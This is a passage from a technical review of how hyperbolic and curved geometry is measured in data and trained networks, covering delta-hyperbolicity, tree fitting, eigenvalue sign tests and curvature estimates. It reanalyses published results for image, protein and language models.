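If the curvature of the hyperbolic space is a free parameter, flat space can never fit better under perfect optimisation, because the curvature can be set so close to zero that the hyperbolic plane is practically flat over the region the points occupy. The same is true of a sphere with a large enough radius. We should therefore expect slightly lower distortion in a curved space even for flat data. Lubold, Chandrasekhar and McCormick (2020) make a similar point about likelihoods in *Identifying the Latent Space Geometry of Network Models Through Analysis of Curvature*. They note that a sphere with small curvature would probably fit flat data quite well.

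An imperfect optimiser may be better at fitting one space than another. Wang and Smith (2025), in *Geometric Model Selection for Latent Space Network Models*, tested a popular comparison based on stress, the square root of the summed squared errors in the distances. They embedded a network's hop counts in the flat and hyperbolic planes and chose the plane with lower stress. In a network of 62 dolphins, stress was 11.5 higher in the hyperbolic plane than in the flat one. This could not happen if the curvature were free and the search perfect, so the fits must have had a fixed curvature or missed the lowest stress. The software probably contributed, as both embedding methods minimise strain rather than stress.

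Wang and Smith also simulated networks whose nodes had known positions in one of the two planes. The table gives the share of sparse networks that each method labelled correctly.

| Nodes | True plane | Lower stress | Permutation test | Bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Hyperbolic | 99% | 67% | 42% |
| 50 | Flat | 3% | 77% | 78% |
| 100 | Hyperbolic | 100% | 94% | 61% |
| 100 | Flat | 0% | 61% | 69% |
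| 200 | Hyperbolic | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| 200 | Flat | 0% | 70% | 79% |

Choosing the space with the lower stress labelled every network of 100 or more nodes hyperbolic, whatever its true geometry. The permutation test shuffles the links at random and labels a network hyperbolic if its stress difference favours hyperbolic space more strongly than in 95% of the shuffled networks. The bootstrap test instead uses networks generated from a flat model fitted to the data. Both tests are much better than the raw comparison, but at 200 nodes they mislabelled 30% and 21% of flat networks, respectively, when a test at the 5% level should mislabel only 5%. Two flaws could explain the excess. Shuffling destroys the clustering that flat networks have, and the bootstrap draws each pair's distance separately, so its distances may not fit any arrangement of points in a plane.

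The tests can also change conclusions about real data. In Zachary's karate club, a friendship network, the stress was lower in the hyperbolic plane (18.20) than in the flat plane (24.65), but the p-values were 0.11 and 0.19. Wang and Smith conclude that flat geometry is better. The p-values show only that the evidence for hyperbolic geometry is weak, because failing to reject flat geometry is not evidence for flat geometry.

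Rounding limits how much of hyperbolic space a computer can use. In the Poincaré ball, a point at hyperbolic distance r from the centre is at a Euclidean distance of about 2e⁻ʳ from the edge. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so the last usable point is at a hyperbolic distance of 17.3 from the centre. With 64-bit numbers the limit is 37.4. A tree with ten levels and links of length 5, drawn outwards from its root, would need a radius of 50, which exceeds both limits.

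The hyperboloid, another common set of coordinates for hyperbolic space, loses precision at a smaller radius. Its distance formula subtracts large, nearly equal numbers when two points are close together but far from the origin. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in cosh d reaches about 1 at a radius of 9, which makes short distances there meaningless (own calculations). Rounding can thus make a deep tree look less hyperbolic than it is. Limiting the radius to avoid rounding problems also affects the floor. If the software stops points at a radius of 12.2, as Khrulkov and colleagues did, the best circle in the table above has a spread of 8% instead of 5%. The real and random points therefore need the same numerical settings, as well as the same optimiser, number of restarts and range of curvatures.

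### Fitting a tree

Directly fitting a tree avoids having to choose a curvature. In *Fitting trees to ℓ1-hyperbolic distances*, Yim and Gilbert (2024) developed an algorithm whose total error is bounded by the average δ.

1. Choose a base point w, and let M be the largest distance from w to any other point.
2. Replace each distance d(x, y) by 2M − 2(x|y)_w, where (x|y)_w is the Gromov product. If the original distances form a tree, the new ones are ultrametric.
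3. Go through the pairs from closest to farthest, linking each pair in turn. Merge two clusters once every point in each has links to at least half of the points in the other.
4. Set the fitted distance between two points to the length of the link at which their clusters merged, and reverse step 2.

For a suitable base point, the sum of the errors over all pairs is at most 8 times the mean δ times the number of triples of the other n − 1 points. Dividing by the number of pairs gives an average error of at most about 2.7n times the mean δ (own calculation). Unlike the result of Chatterjee and Sloman, this bound is explicit, but it grows with the number of points. For 1,000 points in 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, it allows an average error of 29 times the typical distance, although a simple star tree has an average error of only 1.4% of that distance (own calculation). A good fit can therefore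 occur without any hierarchy, so tree fitting also needs a random floor. An advantage of tree fitting is that it returns the tree, so one can see whether it has branches or is just a star.

Yim and Gilbert applied their algorithm to four networks commonly used to test machine learning on graphs. They compared it with other algorithms, including neighbour-joining, a standard method from evolutionary biology. They reported errors in hops, averaged over pairs of nodes.

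| Network | Nodes | Maximum δ | Mean δ | Guaranteed error | Yim and Gilbert's algorithm | Neighbour-joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. elegans | 452 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 158 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Airport | 3,158 | 1 | 0.18 | 1,547 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| Cora | 2,485 | 11 | 0.36 | 2,376 | 2.42 | 1.06 |
| CS PhD | 1,025 | 6.5 | 0.51 | 1,385 | 2.60 | 1.35 |

The mean δ ranks the four networks in the same order as either algorithm's error, but the maximum δ doesn't. Four networks are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports reporting the mean alongside the maximum.

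For comparison, Yim and Gilbert added 500 random links to each of five trees, choosing the link lengths to keep δ below about 0.2. The best algorithm for each of these graphs had an average error between 0.0006 and 0.044 hops. Yim and Gilbert conclude that the four standard networks are quite far from tree-like, which is fair if "tree-like" means close to an exact tree. But the comparison graphs were built to be nearly perfect trees, so the result does not show that the networks are no more tree-like than random ones. The errors would also be easier to judge as a fraction of each network's mean distance.

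The measured error also depends on the algorithm. Finding the best tree is computationally intractable for most definitions of error, so a fitted tree only gives an upper limit on how far the data are from a tree. Neighbour-joining had about a third of the error of Yim and Gilbert's algorithm on C. elegans but seven times its error on one of the synthetic trees. On the airport network, neighbour-joining took 805 seconds and Yim and Gilbert's algorithm took 29. The choice of base point also affects the result, so Yim and Gilbert averaged over 100 runs. For activations, it would be sensible to run more than one algorithm on both the real and the random points and keep the lowest error for each.

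### Signs of eigenvalues

One can also test whether an exact embedding exists without searching for it. On a sphere of radius 1, the cosine of the distance between two points is the dot product of their position vectors. A matrix of dot products never has a negative eigenvalue, so a negative eigenvalue in the matrix of cosines rules the sphere out. On the hyperboloid,

cosh d(x, y) = x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − x_p y_p,

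which has one positive term and p negative ones. The matrix of hyperbolic cosines therefore has one positive eigenvalue and up to p negative ones. The table gives the rules for a matrix D of distances between K points, with all functions applied entry by entry.

| Space | Matrix | Required signs | Smallest dimension that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −½ D², with row and column means removed | No negative eigenvalues | Number of positive eigenvalues |
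| Sphere of curvature κ | cos(√κ D) | No negative eigenvalues | Number of positive eigenvalues minus 1 |
| Hyperbolic space of curvature κ | cosh(√\|κ\| D) | Exactly one positive eigenvalue | Number of negative eigenvalues |

(Lubold and colleagues print the hyperbolic rule with a factor of 1/κ that reverses the signs, and their formula for its dimension counts zero eigenvalues instead. The last row follows from the formula for cosh d.)

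A star tree with a centre and three outer nodes, for example, fails the flat test because one of its eigenvalues (2, 2, 0 and −0.25) is negative. It doesn't fit hyperbolic space exactly either, because the hyperbolic test gives two positive eigenvalues at every finite curvature. But the fit becomes nearly exact as curvature becomes more negative: the smaller positive eigenvalue falls from 1.6% of the largest at curvature −1 to 0.001% at curvature −25 (own calculation).

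Noise in the distances makes eigenvalues that should be zero slightly positive or negative, so Lubold and colleagues turn the sign rules into three hypothesis tests, one per geometry. For flat space and the sphere, the null hypothesis is that the smallest eigenvalue is not negative. For hyperbolic space, the null hypothesis is that the second-largest eigenvalue is zero. They first estimate the curvature as the value that brings the relevant eigenvalue closest to zero. The search must exclude curvatures near zero, where all entries of the cosine matrices approach 1 and every data set appears to fit. They estimate how large an eigenvalue noise can produce by repeatedly recomputing the distances from subsamples instead of using the ordinary bootstrap, which is invalid for repeated eigenvalues or values at the edge of their allowed range.

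Lubold and colleagues designed the method for networks in which closer nodes are more likely to be linked. They treat each of K cliques (groups of nodes that are all linked to one another) as a single point. The fewer links between two cliques, the greater the estimated distance. In simulated networks of 200 nodes, with K = 5 and four to six nodes per clique, the false rejection rate fell as the cliques grew. It was mostly below the intended 5% for flat and hyperbolic networks but above it for spherical ones. The power to reject a wrong geometry rose as K increased from 5 to 10, but more slowly when the true space was flat, because curved spaces are almost flat at small scales.

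Their simulations of dimension are less informative. The estimate was at least as large as the true dimension in 94% to 98% of cases, but this counts every overestimate as a success.

They also applied the tests to social networks in 75 Indian villages and assigned each village to the geometry with the highest p-value. They classified 36% of the villages as spherical, 26% as flat and 12% as hyperbolic, while the tests rejected all three geometries for the remaining quarter. The rejections are stronger evidence than the classifications because a high p-value can just mean that a test had too little data to reject a geometry, and many of these networks provided only seven or ten cliques.

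For activations, the choice of distance can determine the result in advance. Euclidean distances always pass the flat test, and angles between vectors always pass the spherical test at curvature 1. Equidistant points satisfy the sign rules for all three spaces, as long as the sphere is large enough, because K points can occupy up to K − 1 dimensions (own derivation). The test is therefore useful only with another distance, such as path length in a nearest-neighbour graph, and with many more points than the candidate space has dimensions. The test also assumes a kind of sampling error that the distance between two given activations doesn't have. Comparing the size of the eigenvalues that break the sign rules with their size in random data would make more sense.

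### Triangles and midpoints

The eigenvalue tests assume that curvature is the same everywhere. Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mixed-Curvature Representations in Product Spaces*, introduced a local estimate of sectional curvature, the curvature of a two-dimensional slice through a space. They used it to choose an embedding space that combines flat, spherical and hyperbolic parts.

Let m be the midpoint between b and c, and let a be any other point. In flat space,

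d(a, m)² = (d(a, b)² + d(a, c)²)/2 − d(b, c)²/4.

On a sphere the left side is larger than the right, and in hyperbolic space it is smaller. In a graph, m is a node and b and c are two of its neighbours. The estimate is

ξ = [d(a, m)² + d(b, c)²/4 − (d(a, b)² + d(a, c)²)/2] / (2 d(a, m)).

*Improving Heterogeneous Graph Learning with Weighted Mixed-Curvature Product Manifold* (2023) describes the next step, which is to average ξ over all other nodes a. The resulting score for trees is between −1 and 0.

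For example, take a ring of four nodes m, b, a and c, in that order, and attach a fifth node e to m. Nodes b and c are two hops apart, with m halfway between them (own calculation).

| Reference node | Distance to m | Distance to b | Distance to c | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, across the ring | 2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| e, on the side branch | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The average is 0, which would normally indicate flat geometry, but here a positively curved ring and a negatively curved branch cancel out. Reporting the distribution of ξ avoids this problem. The formula also assumes that m is the midpoint between b and c, which is false when b and c are linked, as neighbours in a nearest-neighbour graph often are. In a complete graph, where every pair of nodes is linked, ξ = 1/8 for every choice of nodes.

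ξ is not in the units of ordinary curvature. Du Plessis and Arsiwalla (2022), in *A Cosine Rule-Based Discrete Sectional Curvature for Graphs*, estimate curvature in the usual units by cutting triangles into right-angled ones and solving

cos(c√K) = cos(a√K) cos(b√K)

for the curvature K, where c is now the longest side and a and b are the other two. They found that small errors in length matter much more when curvature is negative. With a = b = 1, a longest side of 1.41 gives K = 0, and 1.27 gives K = 1. But 1.77 gives K = −9 and 1.83 gives K = −16, so an error of 3% nearly doubles the result.

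They also warn against very small triangles. If distances are counted in hops and the two shorter sides are each one hop long, the longest side can only be one or two hops. One hop gives K = 2.47, and two hops give minus infinity (own calculations). Larger triangles allow more values, but the curvature may change across them.

In *Asymptotically Normal Estimation of Local Latent Network Curvature*, Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick (2022) derive another curvature estimator from triangle sides and midpoints. The estimator needs only a distance matrix. They prove that its error approaches a normal distribution, so estimates of local curvature can be given a margin of error.

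For activations, the obvious midpoint of two vectors is their average, but the flat-space formula then holds exactly, so the estimated curvature is always zero. Using a midpoint from a nearest-neighbour graph avoids this, but the graph's bias then affects the estimate. In high-dimensional noise, a node's neighbours are rarely linked to one another. If a, b and c are all neighbours of m and the shortest path between any two of them runs through m, then ξ is −1, the same as in a tree (own calculation).

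## Delta-hyperbolicity reported for trained networks

Researchers have published δ values for image classifiers, language models and models of protein sequences. Khrulkov and colleagues measured image features, and *Fully Hyperbolic Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (Bdeir, Schwethelm and Landwehr, 2023) extended the measurement to intermediate layers. *Uncovering Hierarchical Structure in LLM Embeddings with δ-Hyperbolicity, Ultrametricity, and Neighbor Joining* (Chourasia, Ali and Patterson, 2025) studied protein models, although its title refers to large language models (LLMs).

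Two unrelated groups with first authors named Yang have measured the δ-hyperbolicity of language models. Menglin Yang's group works on hyperbolic fine-tuning and published its first δ values in *Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024). Zhichao Yang and colleagues produced the atlas of hidden states. The table gives the published figures, unconverted, for Euclidean distance, although Chourasia and colleagues also used the Poincaré distance.

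| Study | Points | Layer | Statistic | Values | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrulkov and colleagues | 1,000 images | Final features | Maximum from one base point, 2δ/diameter | 0.17–0.26 | Sphere, half-sphere, disc, tree |
| Bdeir and colleagues | CIFAR-100 test images | Five stages of ResNet-18 | Same as Khrulkov and colleagues | 0.18–0.26 | None |
| Menglin Yang and colleagues | Tokens of one prompt | Token embeddings | Maximum, 2δ/diameter | 0.06–0.12 | Sphere, disc, three graphs |
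| Menglin Yang and colleagues | Tokens of one prompt | Last layer | Maximum, 2δ/diameter | 0.23–0.34 | Same |
| Chourasia and colleagues | 186 to 949 proteins | One vector per protein | Mean, not normalised | 0.04–1.62 | Sphere, disc, dense graph |
| Zhichao Yang and colleagues | Tokens of one prompt | All layers | 2,000 quartets, δ/diameter | 0.31–0.996 | Untrained network, no values given |

None of the studies reports δ for random points with the same effective dimension as its data.

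### Image features

Khrulkov and colleagues used three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CUB contains photographs of birds, and MiniImageNet contains 100 of the ImageNet classes. Each value below has a standard deviation of at most 0.02 across samples. The last column gives an estimate of the maximum δ_rel of Gaussian noise that varies equally in all directions (own calculation), assuming that the features come from each network's usual feature layer.

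| Network | Dimensions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | MiniImageNet | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 512 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Inception v3 | 2,048 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| VGG19 | 4,096 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

No set of features has a lower delta-hyperbolicity value than random vectors of the same dimension. The ResNet34 values are close to those of the random vectors, and the others are about two to three times as high. The low values therefore don't show that the features are more tree-like than random vectors.

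Real features probably have a lower effective dimension than this noise, so it may be the wrong comparison. Noise with an effective dimension between roughly 270 and 720 would reproduce the measured range. If the features had an effective dimension of only 100, noise of the same dimension would score about 0.39, and all the measured values would be well below that (own estimates), which would be evidence of some grouping. Khrulkov and colleagues do not report the effective dimension, so their values don't establish whether the features are more grouped than noise.

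MiniImageNet has the lowest value for all three networks, possibly because the networks learned to separate exactly these classes. Compact clusters at similar distances from each other resemble a star tree, which has a δ of zero even with no hierarchy among the classes.

Bdeir and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and measured δ_rel on the test images after each stage. The values were 0.26 after the first convolution and then 0.19, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.21 after the four blocks. They conclude that all the intermediate layers are highly hyperbolic, and they cite the differences between blocks to argue for using hyperbolic layers only where δ_rel is lowest.

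This conclusion also needs a baseline, which depends on how the feature map is turned into a vector. Averaging each of the first convolution's 64 channels over the image gives 64 numbers, and equal-variance noise of that dimension would give a value of about 0.46. Keeping every position of a 32 × 32 map gives 65,536 numbers, and noise would give about 0.02 (own estimates, for samples of 1,000 images). Bdeir and colleagues do not specify which they did, so 0.26 could be far below the noise level or far above it. The values also rise and fall from block to block. If they vary between samples as much as those of Khrulkov and colleagues, the difference between 0.18 and 0.21 is too small to guide the design of a network.

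Sinha, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings*, measure how closely features follow a particular hierarchy, such as the one that groups cats and dogs under animals, which a low δ would not show. They compute the correlation between distances in a known tree of class labels and distances between the average features of each class. They also train networks to increase this correlation, but it stayed below 1 for a 512-dimensional network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, even on the training data.

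The paper attributes the problem to flat space, claiming that it cannot hold such a tree exactly in any number of dimensions. That is true if the tree's inner nodes are among the points, but the paper's second example uses only the leaves, and there the claim is wrong. The example has two classes in one group and three in another, with distances of 2 within groups and 4 between them. The paper shows that these distances don't fit in three dimensions, but they do fit in four. The group of three can form an equilateral triangle around the origin in the first two coordinates, with the group of two at (±1, 3.70) in the other two (own calculation). A trained network could therefore have exactly hierarchical distances between its classes, with a δ of zero, while working entirely in flat space.

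### Tokens in mathematical prompts

Menglin Yang and colleagues treated each prompt as a separate set of points, with one point per token. They measured δ_rel for LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B on four collections of mathematical word problems and averaged it over the prompts in each collection. The table shows δ_rel averaged over the four models, along with the accuracy of GPT-3.5, which they used to measure the problems' difficulty.

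| Data set | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Token embeddings | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 87.4% | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| SVAMP | 69.9% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K | 56.4% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| AQuA | 38.9% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

They describe both layers as strongly hyperbolic compared with several reference spaces. In their comparison, δ_rel was 0.99 for a sphere, 0.62 for a dense random graph, 0.40 for a scientific citation network, 0.14 for a hyperbolic disc and 0 for a tree. But they measured distances along the sphere's surface and along the graphs' links, whereas δ_rel computed from Euclidean distances between activations cannot exceed 0.586. They also did not test high-dimensional noise. For a prompt of about 50 tokens and 1,000 sampled quartets, noise would reproduce the token-embedding values at an effective dimension between about 500 and 2,000, and the last-layer values at one between about 40 and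 100 (own estimates). The last layer's higher δ_rel could therefore arise simply because its activations vary in fewer directions than the token embeddings do.

Menglin Yang and colleagues also take a rise in δ_rel with problem difficulty as evidence that the hierarchy of difficult problems is harder for models to represent. They labelled each problem as easy, medium or hard using GPT-4 Turbo and manual review. In the last layer of LLaMA3-8B, δ_rel rose from 0.23 for easy problems to 0.26 for hard ones, and the other models showed similar increases. However, only 61 of the 2,811 problems were hard, and 52 of those came from AQuA, so difficulty can hardly be separated from the style and length of AQuA's questions.

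The token embeddings provide stronger evidence against their explanation. In LLaMA-7B, δ_rel rose from 0.09 for easy problems to 0.11 for hard ones before any layer had processed the text. A model's difficulty in solving a problem cannot affect these vectors, which depend only on the tokens in the prompt. δ_rel may be higher for hard problems just because they contain more tokens, since a larger set of points tends to have a higher maximum δ.

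The fine-tuning comparison by Menglin Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the same prompts before and after training. They trained the models on mathematical problems with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Last-layer δ_rel fell in every reported comparison. For Gemma-7B on AQuA it fell only from 0.31 to 0.30, but for LLaMA-7B it fell from 0.34 to 0.24. They attribute the fall to better-learned hierarchies, but spreading the variance over more directions would also lower δ_rel.

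In *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, which presents a later version of their method, Yang, B B and colleagues (2024) again concluded that the token embeddings of each prompt are markedly tree-like. They added evidence from vector lengths. In LLaMA3-8B, function words such as "to" and "is" had an average length of 0.35, category words such as "animal" and "fruit" 0.50, and specific words such as "dog" and "apple" 0.57. They interpret this as a hierarchy, with general words near the centre and specific words farther out.

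The lengths are weak evidence for such a hierarchy. The function words also occur far more often than the others, and in LLaMA-13B the category words and specific words have almost the same average length, 1.49 and 1.50. More importantly, differences in length don't create branches, and in high-dimensional data they mostly cancel out of δ. A direct test would check whether "apple" is closer to "fruit" than to "animal". Menglin Yang and colleagues themselves caution that the frequency distribution alone does not guarantee a hierarchy in the embeddings.

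### Protein models and a reversed subtraction

Chourasia and colleagues compared four protein models, SeqVec, ESM-2, TAPE and ProtT5, which process chains of amino acids much as language models process words. They used a set of 186 proteins, half of which bind to DNA, and two sets of short proteins, 901 tested against lung cancer cells and 949 against breast cancer cells. For each set they computed δ, a measure of how far triangles depart from ultrametric distances, and a score based on neighbour-joining. They conclude that ProtT5 is the most tree-like model and SeqVec the least, and that this helps explain why ProtT5 was better at predicting DNA binding.

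Their printed algorithm reverses the subtraction in Gromov's inequality, so it does not compute δ. It takes (a|c)_w minus the smaller of (a|b)_w and (b|c)_w, so the largest value it can return for a quartet is (L − S)/2 instead of (L − M)/2. The four-leaf tree used earlier to introduce δ has sums of 7, 11 and 11, so this value is 2, the length of the middle link, when it should be 0. Long branches, which make a hierarchy clearer, therefore raise the score.

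The published results suggest that the code contained the same error. In every row of the tables, the standard deviation is between 1.9 and 2.3 times the mean. For Gaussian noise, the printed algorithm gives a ratio of about 2.3 because some of the values it returns are negative, while the correct formula gives about 0.8 (own calculation). The method also barely distinguished two spaces with opposite curvature in the calibration, where a sphere averaged 0.32 and a hyperbolic disc 0.29.

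The scores also depend on the length of the vectors, because Chourasia and colleagues did not divide by any distance. Their neighbour-joining score makes it possible to correct for this. It is the average size of the entries

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) D(i, j) − Σₖ D(i, k) − Σₖ D(j, k),

where D holds the distances between n proteins. The triangle inequality makes every entry negative, and their average is exactly −n times the mean distance (own derivation). The score therefore contains no information about trees, but dividing it by n recovers the mean distance. The table uses this to rescale the published δ averages for Euclidean distance (own calculation).

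| Model | DNA-binding set, published | Divided by mean distance | Lung cancer set, published | Divided by mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqVec | 1.62 | 0.041 | 0.59 | 0.019 |
| ESM-2 | 0.87 | 0.176 | 1.09 | 0.036 |
| TAPE | 0.42 | 0.037 | 0.59 | 0.050 |
| ProtT5 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 0.040 |

ProtT5 looked most tree-like mainly because its vectors are close together. On the DNA-binding set, SeqVec's published score is 39 times ProtT5's, but only 1.7 times after rescaling. On the lung cancer set, SeqVec has the lowest rescaled score of the four models, and the rescaled values for the breast cancer set are nearly the same. Rescaling the ultrametric measure also puts SeqVec ahead of ProtT5 on both cancer sets. Even the rescaled values do not measure δ, so they cannot establish which model is the most tree-like.

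### The atlas of language model hidden states

The atlas is much larger than the earlier studies. Zhichao Yang and colleagues ran 2,748 prompts through ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. They computed one value per prompt at the embedding layer and every later layer, which gives 818,904 measurements. The prompts came from MATH500 (mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming tasks), WinoGrande (sentences with an ambiguous reference) and TruthfulQA (questions that test truthfulness). They sampled 2,000 quartets of tokens for each measurement, but they do not state whether they took the maximum or the mean.

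They describe depth as the most stable factor. The table shows their medians for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where "middle" means the layers 35% to 70% of the way through the model.

| Data set | Embedding | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

All ten models had lower delta-hyperbolicity at the final layer than in the middle on every data set. Zhichao Yang and colleagues suggest that middle layers have to represent word identity, syntax, context and the task at once, and that no single tree can fit all of these. They suggest that the final layers then keep only what the model needs to predict the next token, which leaves simpler, more tree-like distances. They acknowledge that the measurements do not identify the cause.

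At the final layer, the medians differed by model and by type of prompt.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.422 | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.418 | 0.448 | 0.445 | 0.405 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.526 | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.549 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.476 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.471 |
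| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct | 0.474 | 0.438 | 0.484 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.581 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.600 | 0.694 | 0.644 | 0.624 |

Model size had little effect. Over all four data sets combined, increasing the size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered the median by 0.029 for the base models and raised it by 0.035 for the mathematics models. Zhichao Yang and colleagues put the most emphasis on the difference on HumanEval, where the coder model's median was 0.238 below the base model's. They take this to mean that training on code makes the distances within code prompts more tree-like.

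The coder model has also had instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and the base model has not, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the fairer comparison. With that model, the gap on HumanEval shrinks by more than half, to 0.101. It is still larger than the gap of 0.055 on WinoGrande, and the models are almost equal on the other two data sets. An effect specific to code therefore remains, but instruction tuning could account for more than half of the difference reported in the atlas.

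Prompt length could also affect the results, because a sample of 2,000 quartets covers a much larger share of a short prompt's quartets than of a long one's. A 15-token prompt has 1,365 quartets, while a 100-token prompt has almost four million. Zhichao Yang and colleagues divided the prompts of each data set into four groups by length. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, HumanEval and WinoGrande stayed above MATH500 in all four groups, and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct there was no single length trend. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between these data sets. It is even less likely to explain differences between the base and coder models, because both read the same prompts.

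Zhichao Yang and colleagues then tested whether the coder contrast also holds for text that the models write. They had both models complete 50 HumanEval prompts and measured the final layer on the prompt, the generated code and the two together.

| Tokens measured | Base | Coder | Prompts on which Coder was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.665 | 0.422 | 50 of 50 |
| Generated code | 0.676 | 0.423 | 45 of 50 |
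| Both | 0.656 | 0.418 | 48 of 50 |

For generated code, the coder model also scored lower by 0.356 with cosine distance, by 0.308 after rescaling all vectors to length one, and by 0.287 with centred vectors, so the difference does not depend on one choice of distance. But the two models wrote different programs, and the coder model's were longer (a median of 208 tokens against 142), so the prompt comparison is better controlled.

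A network with random weights is the most direct control for the effect of learning. Zhichao Yang and colleagues tested one architecture with one random initialisation on two of the data sets. They regard the result as initial evidence that the measurements depend on learned weights as well as architecture, but they give no values. The atlas therefore does not show whether an untrained model also has a plateau in its middle layers, or whether its final values drop.

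### Values above the Euclidean maximum

The atlas defines its statistic as δ divided by the diameter, using Euclidean distances. This ratio cannot exceed 0.293, because δ_rel, which is twice as large, cannot exceed 0.586. Every median in the atlas is above this limit, as is every quartile in its tables, the lowest of which is 0.296. The middle-layer values near 0.995 are too high for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, since the ratio then cannot exceed 0.5.

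The differences the atlas reports between models are also too large. Rescaling the vectors to length one limits both models' values to between 0 and 0.293, so they can differ by at most 0.293, but the atlas reports a difference of 0.308.

The results of Menglin Yang and colleagues point to the same problem. They measured a delta-hyperbolicity of 0.23 to 0.26 for the last layer of LLaMA3-8B on mathematical prompts, which is 0.12 to 0.13 without the factor of 2. The atlas gives 0.42 for two closely related Llama models on MATH500. The differences in models and prompts are probably too small to explain a threefold gap.

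The atlas does not link to its code, so the following explanations are hypotheses. A missing factor of 2 is not enough to explain the reported values, because doubling the ratio raises its limit only to 0.586. An inaccurate diameter is also an unlikely explanation. The δ of each quartet is at most 0.293 times the longest distance within that quartet, so the limit holds for any diameter computed over a set of points that includes the sampled quartets.

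The values might contain a constant factor of about 3.4, perhaps because someone divided by the Euclidean limit to obtain a scale from 0 to 1. This would make the final-layer values for Llama agree with those of Menglin Yang and colleagues. But the middle layers would then reach 99.5% of the highest possible value, which is only possible with near-perfect squares. Almost every prompt would have to contain four tokens that form such a square, with both diagonals about as long as the diameter. That seems very unlikely for ordinary text.

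A better candidate explanation is that the code used (L − S)/2, which the algorithm printed by Chourasia and colleagues can also use. This quantity divided by the diameter can reach 1 when a quartet consists of two tight pairs separated by the diameter.

The embedding-layer values fit this hypothesis. Llama and Qwen2.5 models add no position information to their token embeddings, so a word that occurs twice in a prompt produces two identical points. A quartet with two such pairs has S = 0, and its score is the distance between the two words divided by the diameter. That could explain the values of 0.86 to 0.91 for three data sets and the lower value of 0.31 for TruthfulQA, whose short questions seldom repeat two different words. The correct formula gives zero for any quartet that contains the same point twice, so repeated words could not raise δ.

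The middle layers are harder to explain in this way. A value of 0.995 requires at least two tokens with nearly identical activations, far from another close pair, in almost every prompt. The atlas does not report whether such tokens exist. If the hypothesis is correct, however, the atlas labelled as least tree-like the layers that contain its most clearly branched quartets. A quartet with a score of 0.995 would have an S of at most 1% of the diameter, and therefore a true δ of at most 0.5% of the diameter (own derivation).

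Running the code on the four-leaf tree would test this hypothesis. Correct code returns 0, while code that subtracts the smallest sum returns 2/7, or 0.286. A unit square would not reveal the error, because its two smaller sums are equal and both formulas give 0.293.

### Contrasts that could survive a correction

If the error is a constant factor, it doesn't change the direction of any comparison in the atlas. If the code measured a different gap between the pair sums, the models and layers may still differ in their distances, but a lower value would no longer mean that those distances are more tree-like.

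The difference on HumanEval between the coder model and the other Qwen models is the most likely to be real. The models share an architecture and read the same prompts, and the difference between the base and coder models appeared on all 50 prompts in the follow-up and under four distance measures. The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct should be repeated first because it removes most of the effect of instruction tuning. If the hypothesis about (L − S)/2 is correct, the coder model's lower value would mean that its tokens form less sharply separated pairs, which is close to the opposite of the published interpretation.

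The drop between the middle and final layers is less secure, even though it appears in every model. A few tokens with very long activation vectors could dominate the measurements at the middle layers. Widely used software for these models applies a normalisation step to the final layer's output, which makes vector lengths more equal, but returns the middle layers' output without it. If Zhichao Yang and colleagues used such output, the drop could come from this step rather than compression. They checked rescaled vectors for the coder contrast at the final layer, but not for the change with depth. Repeating the depth measurement with all vectors rescaled to length one would separate the two explanations.

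The comparisons between Llama and Qwen also can't isolate a single cause, because architecture, tokenisation and training data all differ between the two families, as Zhichao Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The difference in tokenisation means that the same prompt gives a different set of points in each family. The effects of model size are the least reliable, because the shifts are small (about 0.03) and change sign between data sets.

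## Ricci curvature reported for trained networks

Researchers have used Ollivier-Ricci curvature, κ, to study how a layer changes the neighborhood of a data point and whether some regions of activation space are more tightly connected than others. None of the four studies below reports κ for random points of matching dimension, even though measuring distance in hops can by itself make such points look negatively curved.

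### Ricci flow through the layers

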